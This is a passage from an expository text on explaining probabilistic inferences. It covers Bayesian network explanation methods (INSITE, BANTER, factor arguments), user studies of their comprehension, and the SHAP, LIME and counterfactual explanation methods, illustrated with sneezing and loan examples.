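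*Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks* (Almond, Madigan and Mosurski, 1997) presents a display based on these weights. The display includes an evidence balance sheet, which lists every finding with its weight for or against the hypothesis, and varies the colour and thickness of the graph's nodes and arrows to show the flow of evidence. According to *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* (2022), GLADYS, a 1980s program for diagnosing dyspepsia, already had a table of the factors that supported its conclusion and those that conflicted with it.

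A balance sheet looks as objective as a set of accounts. But each weight depends on the findings that the user has already entered:

| | Harry enters the sneezing first | Harry enters the allergy first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −2.44 | −2.44 |
| First entry | Sneezing +1.62 | Allergy 0 |
| Second entry | Allergy −1.54 | Sneezing +0.09 |
| Result | −2.36 | −2.36 |

Both columns end at a probability of 8.7 percent, although rounding makes the second appear to be out by 0.01. In the left column, strong evidence for a cold appears, and an allergy then cancels almost all of it. In the right column, the allergy comes first and gives Harry no evidence about a cold. The sneezing that follows gives him very little, because he already expected to sneeze.

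Both columns are correct. The left one may suit Harry, who sneezed before he learned about the allergy and wants to know why he should change his mind. But two doctors who enter the same findings for the same patient in different orders would get different balance sheets, and one of them might conclude that the allergy was irrelevant.

### Leaving findings out

Suermondt's INSITE, a system from the early 1990s, avoids this problem. *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* describes it as a system for explaining why the evidence affects the probability of a variable. INSITE removes one finding, recomputes the probability and measures how far it has moved. With both findings, the allergy and the sneezing, Harry's probability of a cold is 8.7 percent. It would be 30.6 percent without the allergy and 8 percent without the sneezing, so the allergy matters far more, whichever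 finding Harry entered first.

INSITE measures the distance between the two results with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a variable with several possible values, if pᵢ is the probability of a value with all the findings and qᵢ is its probability with one finding removed, the distance is

Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.14 for the allergy and 0.0003 for the sneezing. The system also checks whether each finding changes the probability of a cold in the same direction as the two findings combined. Together they raise it from 8 to 8.7 percent. Sneezing also raises it, but the allergy lowers it.

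BANTER, a teaching program for medical students that builds on INSITE, takes a shortcut by entering each finding on its own and comparing the result with the prior probability. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, warn that this can mislead because it neglects the other findings. In Harry's case, sneezing alone adds 22.6 percentage points and an allergy alone adds none, so BANTER would emphasize only the sneezing, even though Harry needs to hear about the allergy.

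Omitting findings one at a time can also miss evidence that matters. Suppose two reliable witnesses both report that Harry sneezed. Removing either report changes almost nothing because the other remains, so each looks worthless. The program has to remove both to show that they matter. But it cannot identify in advance which findings duplicate each other, and 20 findings have more than a million subsets to test.

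Findings also often affect the conclusion through unobserved variables. In Henrion and Druzdzel's full example, the paw marks affect the conclusion about Harry's cold only through a chain that includes the cat and the allergy. INSITE searches for such chains and compares the probability of every variable on them before and after the findings. If a variable's probability hardly changes, INSITE drops the chain, on the grounds that this variable blocks the influence of the findings. It then removes arrows from the remaining chains and recomputes the result to see how much each chain contributes. BANTER rates a chain by the smallest change in probability along it, and prefers the shorter of two equally strong chains. According to Lacave and Díez, INSITE's computing time grows exponentially with the number of nodes and arrows.

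Kyrimi and colleagues wanted explanations fast enough for an emergency department. Their network predicts whether an injured patient will develop coagulopathy, a disorder in which the blood does not clot properly, from what doctors know in the first ten minutes. The explanation has three levels, and the doctor can stop reading after any of them. In their sample case, the first level gives the likelihood of coagulopathy as 11 percent and lists findings that support the increased risk, including blood in the chest and a high-energy injury, and findings that do not, including a systolic blood pressure of 168 and no long-bone fracture. The second level shows the unobserved variables through which the findings affect the prediction, here the severity of the tissue injury and the supply of oxygen to the tissues. The third shows which findings affected each of these variables.

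This is much closer to how a doctor might present a case, but some details could mislead readers. The sample text gives the patient "a 14% INCREASE in risk" compared with an average trauma patient. That is a relative increase, from a little under 10 percent to 11 percent, but a hurried reader could take it for 14 percentage points. The method also lowers its threshold until at least half of the findings count as significant, so the list can include findings that made very little difference.

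### Following signs through the network

The people who thought aloud about Harry reasoned in two quite different ways, and Henrion and Druzdzel turned each way of reasoning into a method of explanation.

Some people traced the effect of a finding from one event to the next, without numbers. The corresponding method gives every arrow a sign. An arrow from A to B is positive if B is at least as probable with A as without it, whatever the values of B's other parents. The program then passes signs from node to node and multiplies them along the way. Each step is one of three kinds, and each kind has its own sentence:

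- A predictive step goes from cause to effect: "A cold may cause sneezing."
- A diagnostic step goes from effect to cause: "Sneezing is evidence for a cold."
- An intercausal step goes from one cause to another cause of the same observed effect: "A cold and an allergy may each cause sneezing. As the allergy explains the sneezing, there is no evidence for a cold."

Suppose Harry is sneezing, has noticed the paw marks and now hears a small dog barking in the next room. Barking is evidence for a dog (+). A dog explains the paw marks, so a cat becomes less likely (−). A cat may cause an allergy (+), so an allergy also becomes less likely. The allergy then explains less of the sneezing (−), so a cold becomes more likely. The product of the four signs is +, which means the barking makes a cold more likely. This chain has four steps and changes direction twice, yet most people can probably follow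 it.

The method's weakness is that it leaves out how much each step matters. The intercausal sentence above is nearly right for Harry, whose probability of a cold ends up at 8.7 percent, close to the 8 percent he started with. But if an allergy caused sneezing with a strength of only 0.3, the signs and the sentence would be the same, while the probability of a cold would be 18 percent, and the sentence's claim that there is no evidence for a cold would be false.

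Signs also fail when findings conflict. Sneezing counts for a cold and the allergy counts against it, so the combined sign is a question mark, meaning the overall effect is undetermined. Lacave and Díez describe a refinement by Renooij and van der Gaag that distinguishes strong influences from weak ones and gives the combined effect the sign of the strong ones. This resolves some cases but would not help where two strong influences almost cancel out, as they do for Harry.

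### Comparing stories

The other way of reasoning was more common. People made up one or more complete stories that fitted what Harry knew. In one such story, he has a cold, there is no cat, and the dog left the paw marks. They then judged whether he had a cold by comparing the stories that included one with those that did not.

A program can do the same by keeping only the variables that matter to the question, finding the most probable combinations of their values and presenting each one as a story, in causal order if possible. If the sneeze is the only evidence, it could report that the most probable story with a cold has a probability of 27.3 percent, while the two most probable stories without a cold, one involving an allergy and the other something like dust, have 34.9 and 34.5 percent. The search for the most probable explanation uses the same combinations, but here Harry can also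 see the alternatives and how close their probabilities are.

The comparison would be exact if the program considered every possible story, but Henrion and Druzdzel warn that leaving out a likely one can cause severe bias. For example, if the explanation omits the dust because "something else" makes a dull story, the probability of a cold based on the three remaining stories is 47 percent instead of the correct 30.6 percent. Stories are also easy to believe. The computation did not choose one story and reject the others, so the text ought to give the probabilities along with the stories.

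### When two findings belong in one argument

Signs and chains treat each line of reasoning separately. This is convenient for the reader, but it fails when the strength of one finding as evidence depends on another. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether a program can present lines of reasoning separately or must combine them.

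A factor argument is a path, or a web of connected paths, that leads from one or more findings through the probability tables to the variable in question. The program computes the argument's effect one table at a time. It multiplies the table by the incoming evidence, adds up the entries for each value of the next variable, and divides by what the table would have given without the evidence, so that only the evidence's contribution remains. The argument's strength is the logarithm of the odds that someone would reach if they started out considering the outcomes equally likely. In an example from *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021), an abnormal X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis together give an effect of 0.9515 to 0.0485 in favour of lung cancer, which is a strength of 2.98.

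Two arguments are independent if multiplying their separate effects gives the effect of the combined argument. Sevilla and colleagues illustrate a failure of independence with two coins, A and B. To make their example concrete, suppose a light comes on only if both coins land heads. The prior odds of the light being on are 1 to 3. Learning that A landed heads multiplies the odds by 3, and so does learning the same about B. Treating these findings as separate arguments multiplies the odds by 9, which gives a 75 percent probability that the light is on, when it is actually certain to be on. A reader given the two arguments separately would miss the point that both coins landed heads. The program combines arguments only when the product of their separate effects differs from their combined effect by more than a threshold.

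In Harry's network, the allergy by itself has no effect on the odds of a cold, while the sneezing multiplies them by 1.88 under the method's formula. Together, they multiply the odds by only 1.09. The natural logarithms of these two factors differ by 0.55, so if the threshold is below 0.55, the program has to present the sneezing and the allergy as one argument. This is the right result, and it doesn't depend on the order in which the evidence is entered.

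The figure of 1.88 is wrong, however, because the weight of +1.62 means that sneezing multiplies the odds by about 5.1. The formula treats both values of an unobserved variable as equally likely, so it ignores how rare the allergy is (one person in ten has it). If sneezing were the only finding, the formula would put the probability of a cold at 14 percent, when the correct figure is 30.6 percent. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for a single step is "purely heuristic". They compared their method with a standard inference algorithm on seven networks of 5 to 37 nodes, using 200 random queries for each network. The average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points, although the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities was at least 0.92. The method therefore seems better suited to deciding which arguments to mention than to stating how strong they are.

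Factor arguments also let a program compare the routes by which a finding affects the conclusion. Sevilla contrasts this with SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. SHAP can show that bronchitis matters to whether a patient is short of breath, but it does not directly show whether this is mainly because bronchitis causes breathlessness or because it suggests smoking, which suggests lung cancer.

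### Measuring each finding given all the others

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) at Monash University combined several of these ideas in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*. Their method measures how much a finding changes the probability given everything else the user knows, and states the change in percentage points. As in INSITE, the order in which the user enters findings does not matter. The method also measures each arrow's contribution by comparing the finding's effect with and without the arrow.

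One example uses a made-up skin condition, Dermascare, in the fictional town of Podunk. People can get it at the beach, and beachgoers tend to use a particular sunscreen. Learning that someone used the sunscreen raises the probability of Dermascare by 28 percentage points. The path through the beach adds 32 points, because using the sunscreen makes it much more likely that the person went there, and the direct path subtracts 4. The user reads that the finding "greatly increases" the probability through the beach, "slightly reduces" it directly and "moderately increases" it overall.

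The breakdown matters to someone deciding what to do. Hearing only that sunscreen raises the probability of Dermascare by 28 points could persuade people to stop using it. But the +32 points reflect what sunscreen use suggests about where a person has been, and a resident who stops using sunscreen but still goes to the beach keeps that added risk. Only the direct path reflects the effect of the sunscreen itself, which is slightly protective.

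In this example the two paths add up to the total. The contributions of separate findings need not. For Harry, the sneezing contributes +0.7 points given the allergy, and the allergy contributes about −22 points given the sneezing. The sum is about −21, although the two findings together *raised* the probability of a cold by 0.7 points. A user who adds up the list will be baffled. Nyberg and colleagues deal with this by describing the interaction whenever it is substantial. Their text gives the effect a finding would have had without the others, then how the others change the situation, and then its effect now. For Harry, a version of it might read:

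> On its own, your sneezing would raise the probability of a cold from 8 to about 31 percent. But you have an allergy, which is enough to explain the sneezing. Given the allergy, the sneezing raises the probability of a cold only from 8 to about 9 percent.

This explanation answers Harry's question, and every number in it comes directly from the network. It is probably the one in this section to give him. The group wrote the explanations for their user test by hand, following templates of this kind. The approach has the same weakness as omission, since each of two duplicate findings contributes almost nothing given the other. Here too, the description of the interaction has to correct for this.

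### Asking what would have happened otherwise

All of these methods explain why a probability has a particular value. Harry might also want to know whether he would have sneezed without the allergy. To answer that, a program has to keep what it has inferred about this occasion, remove the allergy and work out whether something else would have made him sneeze. It cannot just replace "allergy" with "no allergy" among the findings, because the findings would still include the sneeze.

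This is easy to calculate with the noisy-OR, provided that it describes how sneezes really come about. The probability that a cold or some other cause would have been enough is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.08 × 0.9) = 0.165. A person with the allergy sneezes with a probability of 0.916. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.18, so Harry can be told that he probably would not have sneezed without the allergy (82 percent).

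Butz and colleagues describe how to compute counterfactual explanations from a network whose arrows all run from cause to effect, using Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for reasoning about interventions. They note that many of these explanations can be true at once, and that the calculus provides no way to choose among them. For example, someone with heartburn could be told that he would not have it if he had less stomach acid, or if he had eaten a banana instead of fried chicken. Stomach acid is the more direct cause, but what he eats is the one he can control.

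### Limits of size and wording

Harry's network has only three variables, and most of the difficulties grow with the number of nodes. A graph with hundreds of nodes is unreadable, so some software packages let the user collapse parts of it. The number of paths between a finding and a conclusion grows even faster than the number of nodes. Sevilla and colleagues consider their method practical for networks of about 20 nodes. Nyberg and colleagues also restrict theirs to small networks, because it explains every arrow on a path. A program can save time by ignoring long paths or weak findings, but it may then leave out an interaction that mattered.

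The wording of an explanation can also mislead. Sevilla's program writes "causes" when it reasons along an arrow and "is evidence that" when it reasons against one. This produces the sentence "That the patient has lung cancer causes that the patient has a lung disease." Lung cancer is a lung disease, not a cause of one, and the arrow in the network only represents that definition. Builders could prevent this error by recording whether each arrow stands for a cause, a definition or a mere association. Henrion and Druzdzel's program, QIQ, stored causal knowledge separately from the probabilities.

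Verbal probabilities are easier to read than numbers but less definite. Henrion and Druzdzel cite research showing that nuclear safety engineers mean something quite different by "uncommon" than physicians do, and they point out that "unlikely" does not mean the same thing for an allergy to an antibiotic as for a death in an operation. QIQ therefore let users choose the scale and could print the number beside the phrase, as in "Cold is very unlikely (p=0.08)".

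Words for changes in probability are even harder to choose. An early scheme by Elsaesser used the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Under that scheme, a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent made something "a great deal more likely", but the rise in Harry's probability of having a cold from 8 to 30.6 percent made it only "much more likely". Elsaesser and Henrion later found that people's choice of words follows the difference between the two probabilities more closely than the ratio. Sevilla and colleagues base their words on the change in log odds, and call any change between 1 and 10 "strongly". Sneezing raises the log odds of a cold by 1.62, so Harry would read that a cold has become strongly more likely, even though he still probably does not have one. An explanation that describes a change in words should also give the resulting probability.

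Most programs produce their text by filling in templates. Hennessy and colleagues find this too rigid, and note that templates usually put everything in the present tense even when the events happened at different times. A few projects tried harder to suit the reader. The Nice Argument Generator of the 1990s kept one network for the user's beliefs and another for the correct ones, and built its argument from the part the two had in common. But it was designed to produce an argument good enough to convince the user, and such an argument can still leave out the finding that counts most against the conclusion.

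A language model could turn the same content into much better prose. Nyberg and colleagues call this a natural next step, but say it needs high-quality training and a check on the responses to avoid misrepresenting the inferences. The mistakes are likely to be small. For example, "Your allergy rules out a cold" reads more naturally than a template's output, but it is false, because the probability of a cold is still 8.7 percent. People make such mistakes too. Sevilla's paper lists the absence of bronchitis among the observations, but its sample explanation describes the patient as having bronchitis.

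With a Bayesian network, at least, a program can catch many of these errors. It can compute the findings, directions and amounts, give the language model only those to put into words, and then check each claim in the text against the network.

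## Testing whether people understand Bayesian network explanations

A program can check every sentence of an explanation against the network, but this does not show whether the reader understood it. Researchers can assess understanding by asking questions that have right answers or by asking people whether the explanation was clear. Most user studies of Bayesian network explanations have relied on people's opinions, which are easier to collect. These opinions can mislead, because people overrate their understanding of everyday objects such as zips and locks and may do the same with a network.

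### Questions with right answers

Nyberg and colleagues tested people in the UK recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first taught participants the basics with a small network about a car battery. Anyone who got fewer than half of the tutorial questions right could not continue. This rule, time limits and dropouts kept 55 participants from reaching the main study. Of the 124 who reached it, 95 rated their experience with Bayesian networks as low or none.

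The researchers randomly divided these 124 people into four groups of 30 to 32. Everyone saw the network diagram with its probabilities. One group also received explanations in words, another received them as colours and animations on the diagram, a third received both, and the fourth received no explanations. Everyone answered 40 multiple-choice questions about two invented networks, one about the skin condition Dermascare, and earned 25p for each correct answer. Each network came in two versions with the same structure but different correct answers, so that people could not score well using common sense alone.

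The table shows odds ratios, which are the odds of a correct answer with an explanation divided by the odds without one. For example, if someone has a 40 percent chance of answering correctly without an explanation, an odds ratio of 13.5 means a 90 percent chance with one.

| Subject of the question | Number of questions | Words | Pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much a finding changes the probability | 11 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
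| How two causes of the same effect interact | 7 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| The paths through which a finding has its effect | 6 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| A new finding, which requires a further inference about a path | 3 | No significant gain | No significant gain | No significant gain |

The remaining 13 questions were controls that people could answer from the background story. The groups did not differ significantly on these, so the large gains on the other questions probably came from the explanations rather than from more able participants.

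The gains were smallest for interacting causes, where people have to reason about explaining away. Henrion and Druzdzel's volunteers had done this well when they thought aloud without numbers. Tešić asked people for probabilities in similar problems with three variables, and their answers were often far from correct. Some divided 100 percent between the two causes, as though exactly one of them had to be present.

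The group given words and the group given pictures did not differ significantly. Nyberg and colleagues point out that words had an advantage because the questions were also in words, so people could match the phrases. The group given pictures had also scored worse on a test of spatial reasoning. People given both formats did better than those given only pictures on questions about the effect of a finding. The paper also reports that both formats were better than words alone for questions about paths, but its appendix gives a p-value of 0.075 for that comparison, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

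### Reading off an answer

One of the path questions asked how much using the sunscreen raises the probability of Dermascare by making a visit to the beach more likely. Participants only had to find the line in the on-screen explanation that said this path "greatly increases" the probability, then choose the same phrase from the possible answers.

One question that required a further inference asked how the probability of Dermascare would change if we also learned that the person had eaten a Jumbo's ice cream. The explanation of the sunscreen's effect did not mention ice cream, but participants knew from the story that Jumbo's sells its ice cream mainly at the beach, so eating one suggests a beach visit. Someone who had understood the path could have combined this with a fact given in the explanation, that a beach visit makes Dermascare much more likely. People with explanations did not do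 significantly better on questions of this kind than people without them.

The explanations therefore helped people find out what the network had computed, but there is no evidence that they helped anyone predict what it would compute next. Reading the answer in the explanation is enough for a doctor who enters every new test result into the program and receives a new explanation each time. But she has to reason beyond the text if she is deciding which test to order or suspects that the network is missing something.

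The study included only three such questions, so it could have missed a modest gain. Nyberg and colleagues attribute the poor results to limited training, and people who work with a network every week might well do better.

The participants also rated the system's usability from 0 to 100. The average was 50 without explanations and between 57 and 60 with them. People who had answered more questions correctly tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of 0.41), although nobody had told them their marks. Ratings can therefore be a partial guide to performance, but with a correlation of this size, many people could like the system and still do badly.

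### Asking people what helped them

Sevilla and colleagues compared their factor arguments with the earlier method by Kyrimi and colleagues, which sorts the findings by whether they support a change in probability, and with a plain statement of how the probability had changed, with no reasons. The 25 participants were computer scientists and engineers from among the researchers' professional contacts, although the researchers present the study as an evaluation in the medical domain and the Bayesian network was about lung disease. They dropped four participants for misunderstanding the task or rushing through it.

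Each participant saw two cases and rated, from 1 to 5, how much each explanation helped them understand how and why the probability had changed. Factor arguments scored 4.1, the plain statement 3.24 and the earlier method 3.15. When participants chose the most helpful explanation, factor arguments received 27 votes, the plain statement 9 and the earlier method 5. The difference is large, but the significance test treats these 41 votes as independent, even though they came from about half as many people.

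Surprisingly, the earlier method scored no better than giving no reasons at all. Some participants could not tell why it had disregarded certain evidence, or what it meant for a factor not to support a change. Kyrimi and colleagues had designed the method for emergency doctors, who might not have had these problems. Some people also found factor arguments too detailed. Factor arguments scored 3.83 for how easy the text was to follow, and the plain statement scored 3.63, which is not a significant difference.

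In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025), Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín tried factor arguments on a wider audience. They also recruited 124 people through Prolific, in a separate study. In one of its two cases, a car with anti-lock brakes but no airbags had been in an accident, and the medical costs were about $10,000. These facts raised the network's probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 percent. Participants rated this prediction, then read an explanation of it and rated that. Most agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it.

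The paper concludes that explanations "significantly improved user understanding and trust", but its design cannot establish this. The study had no group without explanations and did not test what people had understood afterwards. The before and after ratings are not comparable either, because people first rated whether the prediction was clear and justified, and later rated whether the explanation was clear, helpful and improved their trust.

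The results also come from a more select group than the title suggests. Babakov and colleagues excluded 25 people who scored below 4 out of 5 on an introductory quiz and 11 others, most of them for being too quick. Even the remaining 88 had not been introduced to explaining away, which the researchers thought too difficult for the general public, although both cases involved it.

The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Participants wanted to know how much each fact had counted and where the starting probabilities came from. Several noticed that the words did not match the numbers. In the text, one line of reasoning "weakly raises" the likelihood of severe damage, while the diagram beside it showed the jump from 12.8 to 55.3 percent. The text described one path and the diagram showed the combined effect of all the findings, but nothing on the screen explained this.

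### Detective stories and misread diagrams

In *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), Raphaela Butz and three colleagues turned their study into a detective game. The participant leads an investigation into the death of a man called Mark, whose body has stab wounds. A woman called Jane has testified that she had a knife. The detective's team gives the participant five sets of notes, all based on the same Bayesian network. Four use different explanation methods, and the fifth is just the network, disguised as another method.

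In her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks*, Butz (2024) explains this design. The researchers were interested in medicine, but doctors were hard to reach during the pandemic, and a game seemed more likely to keep other people interested until the end. Most of the questions were open-ended, and each participant could compare all five sets of notes. Nyberg and colleagues credit the study with measuring comprehension, but Butz writes that it measured whether people said they understood, not whether they did.

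She found that people often think in terms of scenarios and find short sentences or arguments easier than tables with additional probabilities. This agrees with what Henrion and Druzdzel observed when people thought aloud about sneezing. However, a murder lends itself to storytelling more than a blood test does. One of the four methods also had an advantage, because it explains legal evidence through scenarios and the network came from the paper that proposed it. In a further study for the thesis, participants preferred alternative scenarios they could control themselves.

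Most participants found the network diagram the easiest of the presentations, but it was open to misinterpretation, and Butz advises against relying on it alone. The quiz by Babakov and colleagues shows what such mistakes can look like. After an illustrated introduction, 121 people answered questions about a five-variable network on lung cancer:

- Only 65 percent could identify an example of a node. Sixteen people chose an arrow instead, and 22 chose a probability.
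- Seven people thought that lung cancer causes smoking, when the arrow runs the other way.
- Fifteen people thought that an abnormal X-ray could not affect any other variable, because no arrow leads out of it.

Anyone who makes the last mistake will find diagnosis with a Bayesian network baffling, because it requires reasoning from effects back to causes. If the diagram feels easy, they will have no reason to ask for help.

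### What experts include

In Tešić and Hahn's case study, three experts wrote 83 answers explaining why probabilities in four networks had changed. Tešić reports that a fourth expert compared the answers and found that they differed mostly in presentation rather than substance.

In one of the networks, the probability of rain starts at 20 percent and rises to about 32 percent when we learn that the grass is wet. It then falls to about 11 percent when we learn that a nearby wall is wet too. One expert explained that the wet wall makes it much more likely that the sprinkler was on, which lowers the probability of rain by more than the wet wall itself raises it. Experts also gave a counterfactual explanation, that the wall would more likely have been dry if it had rained.

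A program that only names the most probable cause would output "the sprinkler". The experts often named that cause too, but also related it to the rest of the evidence. A list of findings with their weights would show that the wall counts against rain, but not the reason, which is that sprinklers wet this wall more often than rain does.

The experts could also explain why a finding had made no difference. In a network whose variables are just letters, C has a probability of 75 percent if A and B are both true or both false, and 25 percent otherwise. B is as likely to be true as false, so learning that A is true leaves C at 50 percent, the average of the two. A program that reports only findings with a noticeable effect would leave A out, although a user who had just entered it might well wonder why nothing changed.

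Newer methods have adopted some of this. Nyberg and colleagues' explanations describe what effect a finding would have had without the others. Sevilla and colleagues' program can contrast what a finding usually implies with what it implies in the present case, but the researchers used its simpler mode in their user test.

The experts used causal language less often for the network of letters than for the networks about lawns, chests and cars. They may have drawn on their knowledge of the world as well as on the arrows, whereas a program has only the knowledge its builders gave it. Tešić also did not test whether the experts' answers helped anyone else.

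### Small networks and invented cases

The networks in these user studies were small. The Dermascare network has seven variables and the lung disease network has eight, whereas Quick Medical Reference, a diagnostic program that Butz describes, covered over 600 diseases and 4,000 symptoms.

The participants also had little at stake. A wrong answer about Dermascare cost 25p, and nobody had to treat a patient or pay an insurance claim. Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently if they were personally or professionally responsible for relying on a prediction. They mention that 16 medical experts took part in an earlier evaluation of Kyrimi and colleagues' method, but studies with such users are rare.

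Nyberg and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the network. This makes sense in a test of whether people understand the network, but a doctor also has to notice when the network is wrong, perhaps because its builders left out her patient's disease. None of these researchers tested whether explanations help people notice errors in a faulty network.

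## Explaining a learned model and checking that the explanation is true of it

Unlike a Bayesian network, a learned model such as a neural network has no probability tables that a program can check an explanation against. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Even this network has 941 weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight corresponds to a reason. Many explanation methods therefore ignore the weights and instead change the input, run the model again and record how the output changes.

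The results depend on which changes a method tests. Suppose the bank's model estimates an applicant's risk of default, and only two facts affect the estimate. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.50.

| High debt | Short credit history | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 0.20 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 | Refuse |

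The refused applicant has both problems. Either one alone would have added only 0.10 to her risk.

### Dividing the risk between the inputs

The simplest feature attribution method removes one problem at a time and measures how much the risk falls. Without the high debt, the applicant's risk would be 0.20 instead of 0.70, so the debt gets 0.50. The short history also gets 0.50, which brings the total to 1.00, more than her entire risk. This happens because most of the added risk comes from having both problems together, and the method counts that combined effect twice. If the method instead starts with an applicant who has neither problem and adds one at a time, each problem gets only 0.10, and the total leaves out the combined effect.

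Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could arrive. If the debt arrives first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20. If it arrives second, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.70. The average of 0.10 and 0.50 is 0.30. The history gets 0.30 too, and together they account for the full 0.60 by which her risk exceeds that of an applicant with neither problem. With n inputs, the share of input i is

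φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the output when the model is given only those inputs. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They show that only one way of dividing up an output has three properties: the shares and the starting value add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

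This proof does not define what it means for an input to be absent. A model that expects a figure for debt cannot run without one, so SHAP averages the output over the values that the missing input might have. It therefore starts from the average prediction for all applicants. Suppose half of them have high debt, a tenth have a short history, and the two problems occur independently. The average prediction is 0.18. Learning about the applicant's high debt first raises the prediction to 0.25, while learning about it after the short history raises the prediction from 0.45 to 0.70. The debt is credited with the average of these two increases, 0.07 and 0.25, which is 0.16. The history is credited with the remaining 0.36.

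The model and the applicant have not changed, but her history now looks more than twice as important as her debt, because fewer applicants have a short history. Fixing either problem would still lower her risk by 0.50, so she would be wrong to conclude that fixing her history would help her more.

Exact SHAP values also take a lot of computation. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so programs usually work from a sample of them. Many programs assume the inputs are independent, so they may run the model on combinations that rarely or never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history.

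### Fitting a simpler model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the model with a simpler one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The program makes many altered copies of the input, for example by removing words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula g to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The program looks for the g that minimises

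Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy and D is the distance between them. The setting σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Ω penalizes complexity, for example by limiting the explanation to ten words. If g is linear, its coefficients are the attribution.

In the loan example, a very large σ makes all four rows of the table count about equally. The best linear formula then gives each problem a coefficient of 0.30 and puts the applicant's risk at 0.60, although the model's output is 0.70. With a very small σ, the formula fits her own row and the two rows nearest to it, and each coefficient approaches 0.50. LIME's coefficients can therefore match either the Shapley values or the results of removing one problem at a time, depending on σ, a setting the applicant never sees.

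Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring how badly the explanation fits the model there and showing this to the user. They also describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

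A rough approximation can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it got 94 percent of the test messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. An engineer who checked only its accuracy would probably have kept this classifier.

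### Searching for the nearest different output

A program finds a counterfactual explanation by searching for an input x′ that is close to the applicant's input x but has a different output. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* minimises

λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output she wants. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each by the amount that input typically varies:

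d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between an applicant's value and the median. This formula favours changing a few inputs over making small changes to many, so the explanations are short.

Suppose the applicant could bring her risk down to 0.20 with either £2,000 less debt or six more months of credit history. The program reports the change with the smaller distance, which is the size of the change divided by the input's median absolute deviation. If those deviations are £4,000 and 24 months, the distances are 0.5 and 0.25, so the program reports the six months. Yet she might be able to pay off £2,000 tomorrow. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that different inputs rarely have directly comparable scales. One remedy is to give her several counterfactuals and let her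 choose.

The search can also produce an input that could not exist. In image recognition, much the same computation finds "adversarial perturbations", which are changes to a picture that are too slight for people to notice but make a classifier label it differently. People learn nothing from such a change about what the classifier normally responds to.

A counterfactual describes only some of what an output depends on. For some Black students, the search on the law school network found counterfactuals that changed their race, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not show that race was irrelevant.

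### Three true answers about one loan

All of the following statements are true of the bank's model:

| Method | Result | Question it answers | What the applicant might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with having no problems | 0.30 for each | How can we divide the extra risk of 0.60 fairly? | Deal with both |
| Removing one problem | 0.50 for each | How much lower would the risk be without this problem? | Deal with either, knowing that her risk would be 0.20 |
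| Counterfactual search | Repairing either is enough | What would have changed the decision? | Deal with whichever is easier |

The Shapley values are the easiest to misuse. Someone who reads that her debt contributed 0.30 might expect her risk to fall from 0.70 to 0.40 if she paid it off, but it would fall to 0.20. At this bank the mistake is harmless, because both figures are below the limit of 0.50. If the limit were 0.30, she would wrongly believe that she had to fix both problems. The counterfactual avoids this mistake, but does not show the loan officer that the two problems are much worse together than apart. He would learn more from the four-row table, which is only possible because the example has so few inputs.

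### Retrieving similar cases

A program produces an example-based explanation by measuring the distance from the applicant to each earlier applicant and displaying the closest ones with their outcomes. If the model is right, about seven in ten earlier borrowers with both problems defaulted. A loan officer who finds that only three in ten did has a reason to doubt the output. However, the bank's records are incomplete because nobody knows whether the people it refused would have repaid.

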